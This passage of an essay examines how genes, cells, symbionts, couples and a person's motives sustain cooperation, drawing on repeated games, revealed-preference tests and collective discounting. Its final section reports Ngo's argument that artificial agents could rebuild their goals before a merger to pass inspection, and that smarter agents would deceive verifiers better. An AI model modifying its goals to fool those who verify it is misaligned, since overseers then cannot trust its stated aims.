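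This kind of suppression is policing, not reciprocity. A suppressor spreads because the bodies that carry it do better immediately, so it needs no record of what the distorter did before. It also doesn't deter the distorter, because a gene cannot change what it does in response to a threat.

Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that chromosomes might reciprocate. When an egg forms, one chromosome from each pair enters it and the other normally ends up in a small cell that dies. They speculated that a chromosome might force its way into the egg, and that its partner might retaliate by doing the same in later eggs. If both got into the same egg, the child would have an extra chromosome, as in Down's syndrome. This might explain why the syndrome is more common among children of older mothers, who have fewer future eggs in which a partner chromosome could retaliate. Biologists now attribute much of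 the increase to the decay of proteins that hold paired chromosomes together, a process that doesn't depend on retaliation.

### Why most cells in a body don't compete

An animal's cells usually all descend from one fertilised egg, so they are genetically identical apart from new mutations. This makes *r* in the earlier calculation close to 1, so a gene for cheating mostly harms copies of itself.

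Groups of cells can also form when separate cells come together. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* points out that these groups may contain unrelated cells, including cheats that benefit from the others' cooperation without contributing. For example, when the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* runs short of food, its cells gather into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die and the spores survive, so a strain whose cells avoid the stalk can gain at the expense of others.

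Starting from one cell also limits how far a new cheat can spread. Suppose a mutation makes some cells in a body take more than their share. If one of them becomes an egg, every cell in the next body will carry the mutation, and there will be no cooperative cells left to exploit. That body will probably do badly, and the mutation will tend to disappear with it.

Most animals have a further safeguard, because the cells that will become eggs and sperm (the germ line) separate from the rest early in development. A liver cell cannot enter the next generation by dividing faster, but it can help the germ-line cells, which carry the same genes.

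Comparisons across species support the idea that relatedness matters. In 2013, Roberta Fisher, Charlie Cornwallis and Stuart West compared species whose groups consist of one clone with species whose groups may contain several. Clonal species had more types of cell and were more likely to have sterile cells and to be unable to live as single cells. *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity* counts at least 25 independent origins of multicellular life. On a moderate estimate, only two of these led to complex organisms, the animals and the land plants, and both are clonal. These comparisons don't show how much of this complexity relatedness caused, because cells that stay attached after dividing may have other advantages over cells that have to find each other.

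Cancer shows the limits of these safeguards. Cells that escape the normal controls on division can outcompete their neighbours for years. But the cancer normally dies with the body, so a cancer in another body has to start from new mutations. Shared fate therefore doesn't stop a cancer from growing, but it usually prevents cancers from improving over many generations of hosts. Rare exceptions include a facial tumour that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other.

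A body therefore also needs to police its cells during its lifetime. Many cells with damaged DNA destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some cancerous cells. These defences respond to signs of damage or abnormal growth, but they don't reward a cell for cooperating by treating it better later.

### Mitochondria and the wrong exit

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently and still have their own genes. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* uses them as an example of partner-fidelity feedback, in which helping a partner also helps oneself because the two stay together. A mitochondrion that supports its cell helps the body reproduce, and the body's offspring inherit the mitochondria.

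But in most animals, only mothers pass on mitochondria. A mitochondrial mutation that harms sons and spares daughters therefore doesn't directly reduce its own transmission, though it can reduce that of most nuclear genes, which spend half their time in males. In many plants, some mitochondrial genes block pollen production. This can leave more resources for seeds, which are usually the only way mitochondria reach the next generation. Nuclear genes that restore pollen have evolved in response.

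Mitochondria and nuclear genes both benefit from keeping the body alive, but only nuclear genes benefit from producing males. The parts of a body have fully aligned interests only if they are also passed to offspring in the same way.

### Punishment, or just a weaker host?

Peas and other legumes give carbon to rhizobia, bacteria that live in small growths on their roots called nodules. In return, the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Because each new plant picks up its rhizobia from the soil, the two don't leave offspring together. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* notes that the bacteria can divide in hours, while the plant takes months or years to reproduce, so cheats are much more likely to arise among the bacteria.

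Partner-fidelity feedback could still favour cooperation, because a well-fed plant has more carbon to return. But it works poorly when unrelated strains share a host. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* expresses the return on a symbiont's own help as *Rbx*, where *b* is how much it helps, *x* is how strongly that help benefits the symbionts through the host, and *R* is their relatedness. Suppose one unit of help lowers a symbiont's fitness by 1 and *x* is 3. If we count only this return, helping is worthwhile if *R* is above 1/3. With ten equally common, unrelated strains, *R* is about 0.1, so a strain gets back only 0.3 and the other strains get most of the benefit.

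Under host sanctions, by contrast, the plant gives less to bacteria that supply less nitrogen. If it can do this separately for each nodule, a cheating strain cannot benefit from what bacteria in other nodules produce.

*Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010) uses the theory of employment contracts to distinguish sanctions from partner-fidelity feedback. In its analysis, sanctions require punishment that also harms the punisher, as when a firm loses output by dismissing a worker. Partner-fidelity feedback requires only the host's ordinary response to its circumstances. *I'll get mine, Jack* (Harvard Gazette, 2010) compares a cheating symbiont to infertile soil and a helpful one to a patch of sunlight. A plant may invest less in poor soil and grow towards the light without punishing the soil or rewarding the sun.

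In Weyl and colleagues' model, sanctions that reduce the punisher's own fitness were unlikely to evolve from scratch. One possible reason is that the first plant to punish cheats would bear that whole loss, while other plants would share the benefit of fewer cheats in the soil. Weyl and colleagues also concluded that published data on legumes, and on yucca plants and the moths that pollinate them, fitted partner-fidelity feedback rather than sanctions.

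Other biologists objected that equating sanctions with costly punishment misreads the literature. A plant that cuts off a useless root nodule may save carbon and so benefit immediately. In repeated-game terms, its threat to cut off the nodule is credible even if nobody rewards the plant for carrying it out. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether "sanction" means any response that penalises poor partners or only one that evolved to discipline them.

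### What peas do with a mediocre partner

*Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* found that, before nodules formed, peas could not distinguish a normal strain of bacteria from an otherwise identical strain that fixes no nitrogen. Any discrimination between these strains must therefore happen after nodules form.

Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, gave peas pairs of strains chosen from three. One fixed nitrogen normally, one at about 30% of the normal rate and one not at all. After 28 days, nodules with the 30% strain contained fewer nitrogen-fixing cells if the plant also had the normal strain than if it had the non-fixing one. The 30% strain was thus worse off when the plant had a better alternative, as a supplier might be when its customer finds a better one.

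The nitrogen-fixing cells in pea nodules cannot reproduce, so losing them does not by itself reduce a strain's offspring. The other bacteria in the sanctioned nodules, which can reproduce, were smaller but not fewer after 28 days. In an earlier experiment, their number had fallen sharply by day 56, so sanctions probably reduce the strain's success eventually.

This result counts against the simplest form of partner-fidelity feedback, in which a healthier plant feeds all its nodules better. If that were happening, the 30% strain should have benefited from sharing the plant with a good strain. The experiment shows that support depends on relative performance, but not that this response evolved to punish cheats. A plant that invests wherever it gets the best return, as it might invest in leaves that get more sunlight, would produce the same result.

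Sometimes two strains occupy the same nodule. Underwood and colleagues found that peas then reduced support for the whole nodule, although each plant cell in it contained only one strain. A cheat therefore could not escape by sharing a nodule with a good strain, but the good strain suffered too because its payoffs were tied to the cheat's.

*Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* found that sanctions on a poor strain were milder when it occupied more of the plant's nodules, so a cheat may escape sanctions if it is common enough. Peas responded to differences between nodules across the whole root system and showed no sign of specially comparing neighbouring ones. The plant may compare the nodules' output directly, or it may support any nodule whose output exceeds a threshold set by the plant's overall supply of carbon and nitrogen.

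### Do plants and fungi trade?

The best case for reciprocity comes from plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow into roots and supply phosphorus in return for sugars and fats. Each plant or fungus can have several partners. In a 2011 experiment, plants supplied more carbohydrate to the fungi that were better partners, and the fungi delivered more nutrients to roots that supplied more carbohydrate. Each side's support therefore depended on what it received, and neither controlled the exchange alone.

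A simpler mechanism than the bargaining suggested by the phrase "biological market" may be enough to keep a mutualism stable. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) simulated one plant and one fungus that exchange fixed shares of carbon and phosphorus over ten steps. Each grows by the amount of whichever nutrient it has less of. Neither can change partners or respond to cheating.

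Suppose that on its own the fungus can obtain no carbon, and the plant can obtain only 20% of the phosphorus it could use. Both start at size 1. If each gives 40% of the nutrient it specialises in, Grasso and colleagues' equations imply that the plant reaches a size of about 69. If the plant gives no carbon while the fungus still gives 40% of its phosphorus, the plant reaches only about 17. The plant gains nothing by keeping the carbon, because it already has more than it can use, and without carbon the fungus can't grow and supply more phosphorus. So the plant does worse by cheating even though the fungus never retaliates.

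Stable mutualism evolved in 66% of the 231 combinations of nutrient uptake that Grasso and colleagues tested. Some of the others led to parasitism or extinction. The 66% is a share of the conditions modeled, not an estimate of how often such cooperation occurs in nature. Each organism in the model also has one partner for life. A plant with many fungi might lose much less by starving one of them, so these results don't show that real plants and fungi can cooperate without partner choice.

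New measurements leave both explanations open. Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth*, used a robot to photograph fungal networks growing from carrot roots, typically every two hours. They used mainly the volume of each network to estimate how much carbon the fungus received, and its surface area to estimate how much phosphorus the fungus delivered. On average, the two amounts were roughly proportional, despite considerable variation. This could be because the plant gives carbon in return for phosphorus, or because a fungus that receives more carbon grows larger and so collects more phosphorus.

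Showing that a plant sanctions a fungus takes more than a correlation between what each gives the other. In *From invitation to eviction*, Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026) require evidence that fungi differ in what they contribute, that the plant treats them differently because of it, and that the fungus that contributes less grows or reproduces less as a result. They find strong evidence that plants control where fungi enter the root and how long the points of exchange last, but not enough evidence that plants adjust each point according to what the fungus delivers there. *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* adds that organisms may release useful compounds passively, through leakage or because they have a surplus, so a transfer between partners isn't necessarily made in return for something.

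### How much of an organism needs repeated games?

Cooperation among the genes in a genome, or the cells in an animal's body, seems to depend little on reciprocity. Fair meiosis gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, so most genes gain together. An animal's cells are close relatives because they descend from one cell. Where interests still conflict, suppressor genes and the body's defences can act without any prospect of future cooperation. None of these mechanisms relies on rewarding a gene or cell later for cooperating now, although they all depend on selection over many generations.

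Reciprocity matters more between partners that reproduce separately. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* reports Steven Frank's argument that reciprocity cannot explain cooperation between species either, because it requires memory and recognition and breaks down when partners mix. But a partner fixed in one place needs less memory and recognition. A pea plant doesn't have to recognise a strain of bacteria if it can respond to the nitrogen coming from a particular nodule. Axelrod and Hamilton likewise argued that continuous contact with one partner could replace the ability to recognise individuals.

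Reciprocity may also have helped to bring some parts together. Before host cells began passing the ancestors of mitochondria to their offspring, the two may have exchanged benefits somewhat as plants and fungi do now. Shared inheritance could then have made the exchange easier to maintain. This is speculation, and the early relationship might equally have been parasitism or the capture of one cell by another.

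Sharing a body doesn't give a person's motives the equal division that fair meiosis gives genes. The work motive can take an evening from the rest motive without giving up half of the gain. Shared fate should still keep it from ruining the person's health, because it would lose its own future too. An undetectable breach could distinguish reciprocity from shared fate. Suppose the work motive takes an evening and the other motives can't detect it. It gains if only reciprocity holds the motives together, but loses if shared fate is strong enough.

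## Does the coalition behave like a single utility maximiser?

Biologists can usually treat an animal as having one interest, reproduction, even though some of its genes compete. Economists likewise treat a person, and often a whole household, as having one utility function. Whether this works for a coalition of parts depends on what holds the coalition together.

### Binding deals and fixed weights

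Suppose first that the parts can make binding deals and agree about the probability of every event. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that, under a few assumptions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. He assumed that the members and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, using the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

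The last assumption means that the group's utility can depend only on its members' expected utilities. If a lottery gives an equal chance of plan A and plan B, each member's expected utility is halfway between its utilities from A and B, and the group's expected utility must likewise be halfway between the group's utilities from A and B. The same holds for any other mixture, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant. The weights are positive if the group also prefers anything that benefits one member and harms none.

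Harsanyi assumes that the group maximises expected utility. We can reach a similar result by assuming only that the parts choose an efficient plan, meaning one that is Pareto-optimal even when lotteries over plans are available. Any such plan maximises some weighted sum of the parts' payoffs. In the shared day, keeping to the plan every day gives each part 3 and is the best policy for any weight on the work motive between 40% and 60%. Above 60%, the best policy is for the work motive to grab every day while the rest motive keeps to the plan.

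At exactly 60%, these two policies tie with each other and with any way of alternating between them. The weights then don't determine which policy the parts will follow, so the parts need a further agreement to choose one.

Fixed weights also require the parts to have the same beliefs. If the parts disagree about the facts, an efficient deal shifts weight towards whichever part predicts better, as in Critch's model.

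### The same day, divided differently

If the parts can leave, their weights also change when one of them is tempted to leave. In the earlier example with even days, the person divides the same resources differently depending on which motive had the last lucky day. The person spends 1.10 units of an even day on work and 0.90 on rest if it was the work motive, and the reverse if it was the rest motive.

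A single maximiser might do this if it were indifferent between the two splits, but a small improvement to one of them would then settle its choice. The coalition would keep its choice even if the other split improved slightly. After the work motive's lucky day, when that motive's weight is about 55%, the coalition would choose 1.10 units of work with 0.90 of rest over 0.90 of work with 1.11 of rest. After the rest motive's lucky day, it would choose 0.90 of work with 1.10 of rest over 1.11 of work with 0.90 of rest.

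No utility function that increases with both kinds of time fits these two choices. In the first, the coalition chose 1.10 of work with 0.90 of rest over an option that is better than 0.90 of work with 1.10 of rest. This implies that it prefers 1.10 of work with 0.90 of rest to 0.90 of work with 1.10 of rest, and the second choice implies the opposite.

The coalition as a whole has one fixed objective. The best self-enforcing deal is the plan that, on the first day, maximises a weighted sum of the parts' payoffs among all plans that neither part would ever leave. Someone who knew the starting weights and each part's prospects outside the deal could predict every later choice, but to anyone else the coalition's preferences would seem to change after each lucky day.

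### Consistent choices that serve nobody

A coalition in an inefficient equilibrium doesn't maximise any positively weighted sum of its parts' payoffs. If the work motive and the rest motive grab every day, each gets 1 when it could have had 3, so any such sum is lower than it could have been.

Its behaviour can still be perfectly consistent. An observer who sees only what the person does might conclude that she likes disrupted days. Similarly, an agent stuck in a poor routine because its successive selves distrust one another might seem to prefer that routine. Consistent choices therefore don't show that an agent is serving the interests of its parts. To detect the waste, the observer needs separate evidence of what each part wants, such as what the person does when only one motive is active.

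### Can a longer description restore consistency?

*Why Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent if the options are just cities, but they are consistent if "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" count as different situations. We can treat the even days the same way by including the current weights in the description of each day.

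Financial markets have a similar hidden variable. Two markets with the same traders and prices may hold different portfolios because the traders' wealth is distributed differently. *Why Subagents?* points out that a market therefore has no utility function in general, even if nobody can exploit it.

But the claim that an agent maximises utility becomes trivial if we can include anything we like in the description of an outcome. For example, if outcomes are whole histories, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history that the agent actually produced and 0 to every other. The agent then maximises this function no matter what it did, so the claim predicts nothing.

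The claim rules out more behaviour if we limit how the past can matter. In the even-day example, only the last lucky day counts, so ten lucky days for the work motive followed by one for the rest motive should lead to the same division of an even day as a single lucky day for the rest motive. The model would be wrong if the ten earlier days still made a difference, or if the weights drifted when neither part was tempted to leave. The model also requires each part to keep the same utility function throughout and always value extra time.

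Unlike a utility function, the coalition doesn't rank every pair of situations, even with the weights included. The parts will never jointly decide to move from weights of 55% and 45% to the reverse, or back again, because one of them would lose. The coalition therefore keeps whatever weights it has, just as traders in a market don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth.

*Why Subagents?* also argues that, when there are finitely many outcomes, a committee whose members each have a veto can reproduce any preferences that never go in a circle. Fitting a committee to an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent has real parts. The argument covers only choices without uncertainty, and the essay leaves uncertain outcomes as an open problem.

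### Threats that leave no trace

When the parts of an agent can observe each other's actions perfectly, they never have to carry out the threats that enforce their deal, so the divided agent can look exactly like a unified one.

Suppose δ is 0.45 in the shared day, and each part can shut the day down by making the person too anxious to work or rest. The threat of a one-day shutdown is enough to sustain the plan, provided the parts would not agree to cancel the shutdown. An observer sees only balanced days. A person with a single utility function that favoured balanced days would behave the same way.

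Suppose a treatment makes the shutdown impossible. A single maximiser's choice doesn't change, because she never used that option. But the coalition relied on the shutdown as a threat. Without it, the plan needs a δ of at least 0.5, so both parts start grabbing. An observer can therefore look for division by removing options the agent never takes, though it may be hard to know which of them served as threats.

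A change in the expected future could reveal the same thing. Suppose the person learns that the arrangement will probably end soon, while today's options stay the same. Someone who likes balanced days has no reason to change what she does today, but a deal between two motives may collapse at once. The suspected colluders in Colombia's energy market reacted like this when a reform was announced. A person might also change her behaviour because she wants different things when time is short, so this test works only if the observer can rule that out.

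### What spending reveals about couples

Household data offer a way to test these ideas, because a couple certainly has two parts. Suppose a couple spends 12 a week on coffee, which only he drinks, and tea, which only she drinks. Each has logarithmic payoffs, so his share of the budget equals his weight in the couple's decisions. Coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1 in the first week, and the prices are reversed in the second.

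| | Coffee bought | Tea bought | Cost at the other week's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights, week 1** | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| **Equal weights, week 2** | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| **His weight is 75%, week 1** | 4.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| **His weight is 25%, week 2** | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

With equal weights, the couple could not have afforded either week's purchases in the other week, so the choices don't conflict. If his weight falls from 75% to 25%, the couple could have bought each week's goods in the other week with 1.5 left over. No single household utility function that values both goods can explain those choices.

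The general version of this test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A household reveals that it prefers one bundle of goods to another if it buys the first when it could have afforded the second, or if a chain of such choices connects the first to the second. The axiom requires that the household never buys the second when the first would have cost less. A household's purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when they could have come from maximising some well-behaved utility function.

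*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) applied this test to Russian survey data from 1994 to 2003. It used eight observations of each household's spending on 21 kinds of goods and tested each household separately. All 108 single people passed, but 31 of the 148 couples failed. For seven of those 31 couples, the first two observations were consistent with each other and so were the last six, as if the balance of power had changed once.

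The 117 couples that passed may also have been coalitions. Cherchye and colleagues note that a couple's spending must satisfy the same restrictions as an individual's if its members' bargaining power stays constant.

Economists compare a single household utility function with the collective model, in which each member has their own preferences and the household chooses efficiently, but the weights on those preferences may change with prices and incomes. In *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) showed how to test this model using only prices and quantities, even when members share goods or care about what the others consume. The 2009 study could not reject the collective model for the Russian couples. But few spending patterns could contradict the general model, so this result is weaker evidence than the failure of the single utility function.

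An earlier test used the way demand responds to prices. If a household has one utility function and gets just enough money to make up for any price rise, a small rise in the price of coffee must change how much tea it buys by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of tea changes how much coffee it buys. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this symmetry with Canadian spending surveys and rejected it for couples but not for single people. They also found that couples did not simply pool their incomes, because what they bought depended on which partner earned the money.

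In the collective model, a price change can also affect spending by shifting the balance of power. Two people have only one relative weight between them, so all departures from symmetry must follow a single pattern. Browning and Chiappori could not reject this or their other restrictions on the collective model. Lechene and Preston (2000) derived the corresponding pattern for couples who choose their purchases without coordinating. In principle, price responses could therefore help distinguish an efficient coalition from an inefficient one.

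The results for single people are more relevant to the parts of one mind. If a person's motives often gained and lost power, her spending should sometimes fail these tests too. Neither study found any sign of this. However, eight observations over nine years give few chances to detect an inconsistency, and they would not reveal weights that changed from day to day. These people's motives may also have had steady weights, or may have conflicted over things other than which goods to buy.

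### Patient and impatient parts

Even a binding deal can produce odd behaviour if the parts differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of Constantine, whose discount factor is 0.5, and Patience, whose discount factor is 0.8. They enjoy the same rewards equally and choose the option with the highest total discounted value. If they can have a reward worth 10 to each of them today or one worth 15 to each tomorrow, they take the 10, because its total value is 20 and the other's is 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both rewards are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15.

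The table shows how much the pair values a reward that comes one day later, as a proportion of its value without the extra day. They wait for the 15 if this proportion is above two thirds.

| Days until the earlier reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value kept after one more day of delay | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The pair becomes more patient about distant rewards because Constantine barely cares about them, so the pair mostly follows Patience's preferences. If a group has many members with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, its total value for a reward is proportional to 1/(1 + delay). This is the hyperbolic curve from the discussion of willpower, even though every member discounts exponentially. If a part that cares only about today has half the influence and a part that discounts exponentially has the other half, together they discount quasi-hyperbolically,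 with β = 0.5.

Jackson and Yariv prove a more general result about groups whose members have different discount factors. Suppose the group prefers one plan to another whenever all its members do. If the group's utility function is smooth and meets Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency, the function must follow one member's preferences and ignore the rest. Majority voting doesn't avoid the problem, because it can lead the group to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

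They also ran experiments in which participants chose rewards for other people who had different discount factors. About three quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. The experiments show what happens when one person tries to balance several people's interests, but not how motives within a person bargain.

Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this definition of time consistency combines separate properties. A group is time consistent in the ordinary sense if a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. It is time invariant if it ranks future plans by the same rule every day. Its preferences are stationary if its present ranking of two plans doesn't change when both are delayed by a day. Any two of these properties imply the third. A group that gives weight to members with different discount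 factors cannot have stationary preferences, but it can still be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

To do this, the group must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every day. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, Patience's is about 62% the next day. They then value the 15 at about 10.3 and wait for it, as they had planned. After ten days, her weight is 99%. A binding plan made on the first day has the same effect, and no one has to recalculate the weights.

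Millner and Heal illustrate the difference with twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada is impatient and spends hers faster, while Bertha saves. A planner who returned ten years later and again gave the twins' future welfare equal weight would want to transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, whereas a time-consistent planner would keep the original division. If one person's motives differ in patience, the impatient one has a similar reason to reopen the deal once it has had its share. Without an outside enforcer, the plan's time consistency therefore depends on whether the impatient motive would lose more than it gained by reopening the deal.

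We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether a bias towards the present comes from several steady motives whose weights stay equal or from one self that discounts hyperbolically.

### Should the parts merge into one maximiser?

Ngo asked what could make agreements between subagents binding. In a 2025 essay, he also questioned whether a coalition of expected-utility maximisers should become a single maximiser. In his example, Alice and Bob each value every extra piece of cake equally. If their merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division of the cake has the same total utility, so the smallest incentive could lead the agent to give one of them the whole cake.

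Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose interests come first. But an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery between two options to the better of the two, so the merged agent would have no reason to value the toss. The loser would also have a strong incentive to break the deal. Ngo objects that nothing in a weighted sum protects the two sets of interests separately after the merger. He thinks this makes merging risky for parties that cannot foresee every situation their joint agent will face. The parties may also lie about their utilities to get better terms.

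Ngo therefore suggests that the parties bargain over procedures in which each does best by acting honestly. In the familiar example, one cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Subagents might also vote, take turns at random or each control one type of decision. A procedure can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, but he accepts that the resulting coalition may have no beliefs or goals of its own.

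Readers of the essay replied that someone who values every piece equally would not mind the risk. Suppose a day's resources can make 11 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob, or the reverse, with equal probability. If they always divide the resources equally, each gets 5.25 cakes on average. If the agent always makes cakes for whoever can get 11 that day, each averages 5.5. If extra cake is worth less to people who already have a lot, maximising a weighted sum of their utilities can lead the agent to divide the cake between them.

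Another reader argued that if a proposed merger is not efficient, the parties can find one that both prefer. Each efficient merger maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so the parties would bargain only over the weights. They might toss a coin beforehand when several mergers tie.

Ngo answers that efficiency may require more trust than the parties have. He compares the merger to a marriage. Two spouses who make separate decisions will sometimes work against each other, which is inefficient. They could avoid this if one spouse made every decision and gave proper weight to the other's interests. But once that spouse had all the power, nothing would ensure that they kept considering the other's interests. Both may therefore prefer to keep some power and accept some inefficiency.

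The theory of repeated games supports part of each argument. Suppose Alice and Bob divide one cake every day, and either can end the deal by starting a fight that leaves each with 0.4 of a cake a day from then on. If they toss a coin for the whole cake, the loser gets nothing today and an average of 0.5 on later days. It accepts this only if

0.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 0.8. An equal split gives both 0.5 every day, so neither ever wants to fight. The coin toss and the equal split are worth the same on average, but with δ at 0.7 only the equal split would last. Alice and Bob would then have a reason to divide the cake fairly even though neither cares about fairness. But if they were patient enough, or could bind themselves, Ngo's worry about the loser would disappear.

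One reader proposed a way, which he credited to Tim Freeman, for artificial agents to bind themselves. Two agents jointly monitor the construction of a successor and check that it runs the program they agreed on. One of the original agents then hands its resources to the successor and shuts down. If both did this, neither would remain to leave the deal, so the successor could keep the weights fixed.

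Ngo thinks this works only if the program states its goals explicitly. If an agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret, watching its construction doesn't reveal what it will do. He adds that an agent could gain by changing its own goals before the merger. An agent that claims it will be furious without more cake might rebuild itself to make the claim true, and then pass any inspection. The reader suggested the parties could use records of how each agent was trained to work out its original goals. Ngo doubts this would be reliable, because more intelligent agents would also be better at deception.

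Ngo concludes that how easily agents can merge depends less on whether they maximise expected utility than on whether others can understand their goals. Companies, he argues, can merge relatively easily because they share the simple aim of making money for their shareholders. Royal marriages could likewise unite countries because a royal family's interests were simpler than those of a whole population. By this reasoning, a person's motives are poor candidates for a full merger, since they cannot inspect one another's aims or build a replacement together. Artificial agents might be able to do both, but only if others could verify their goals.
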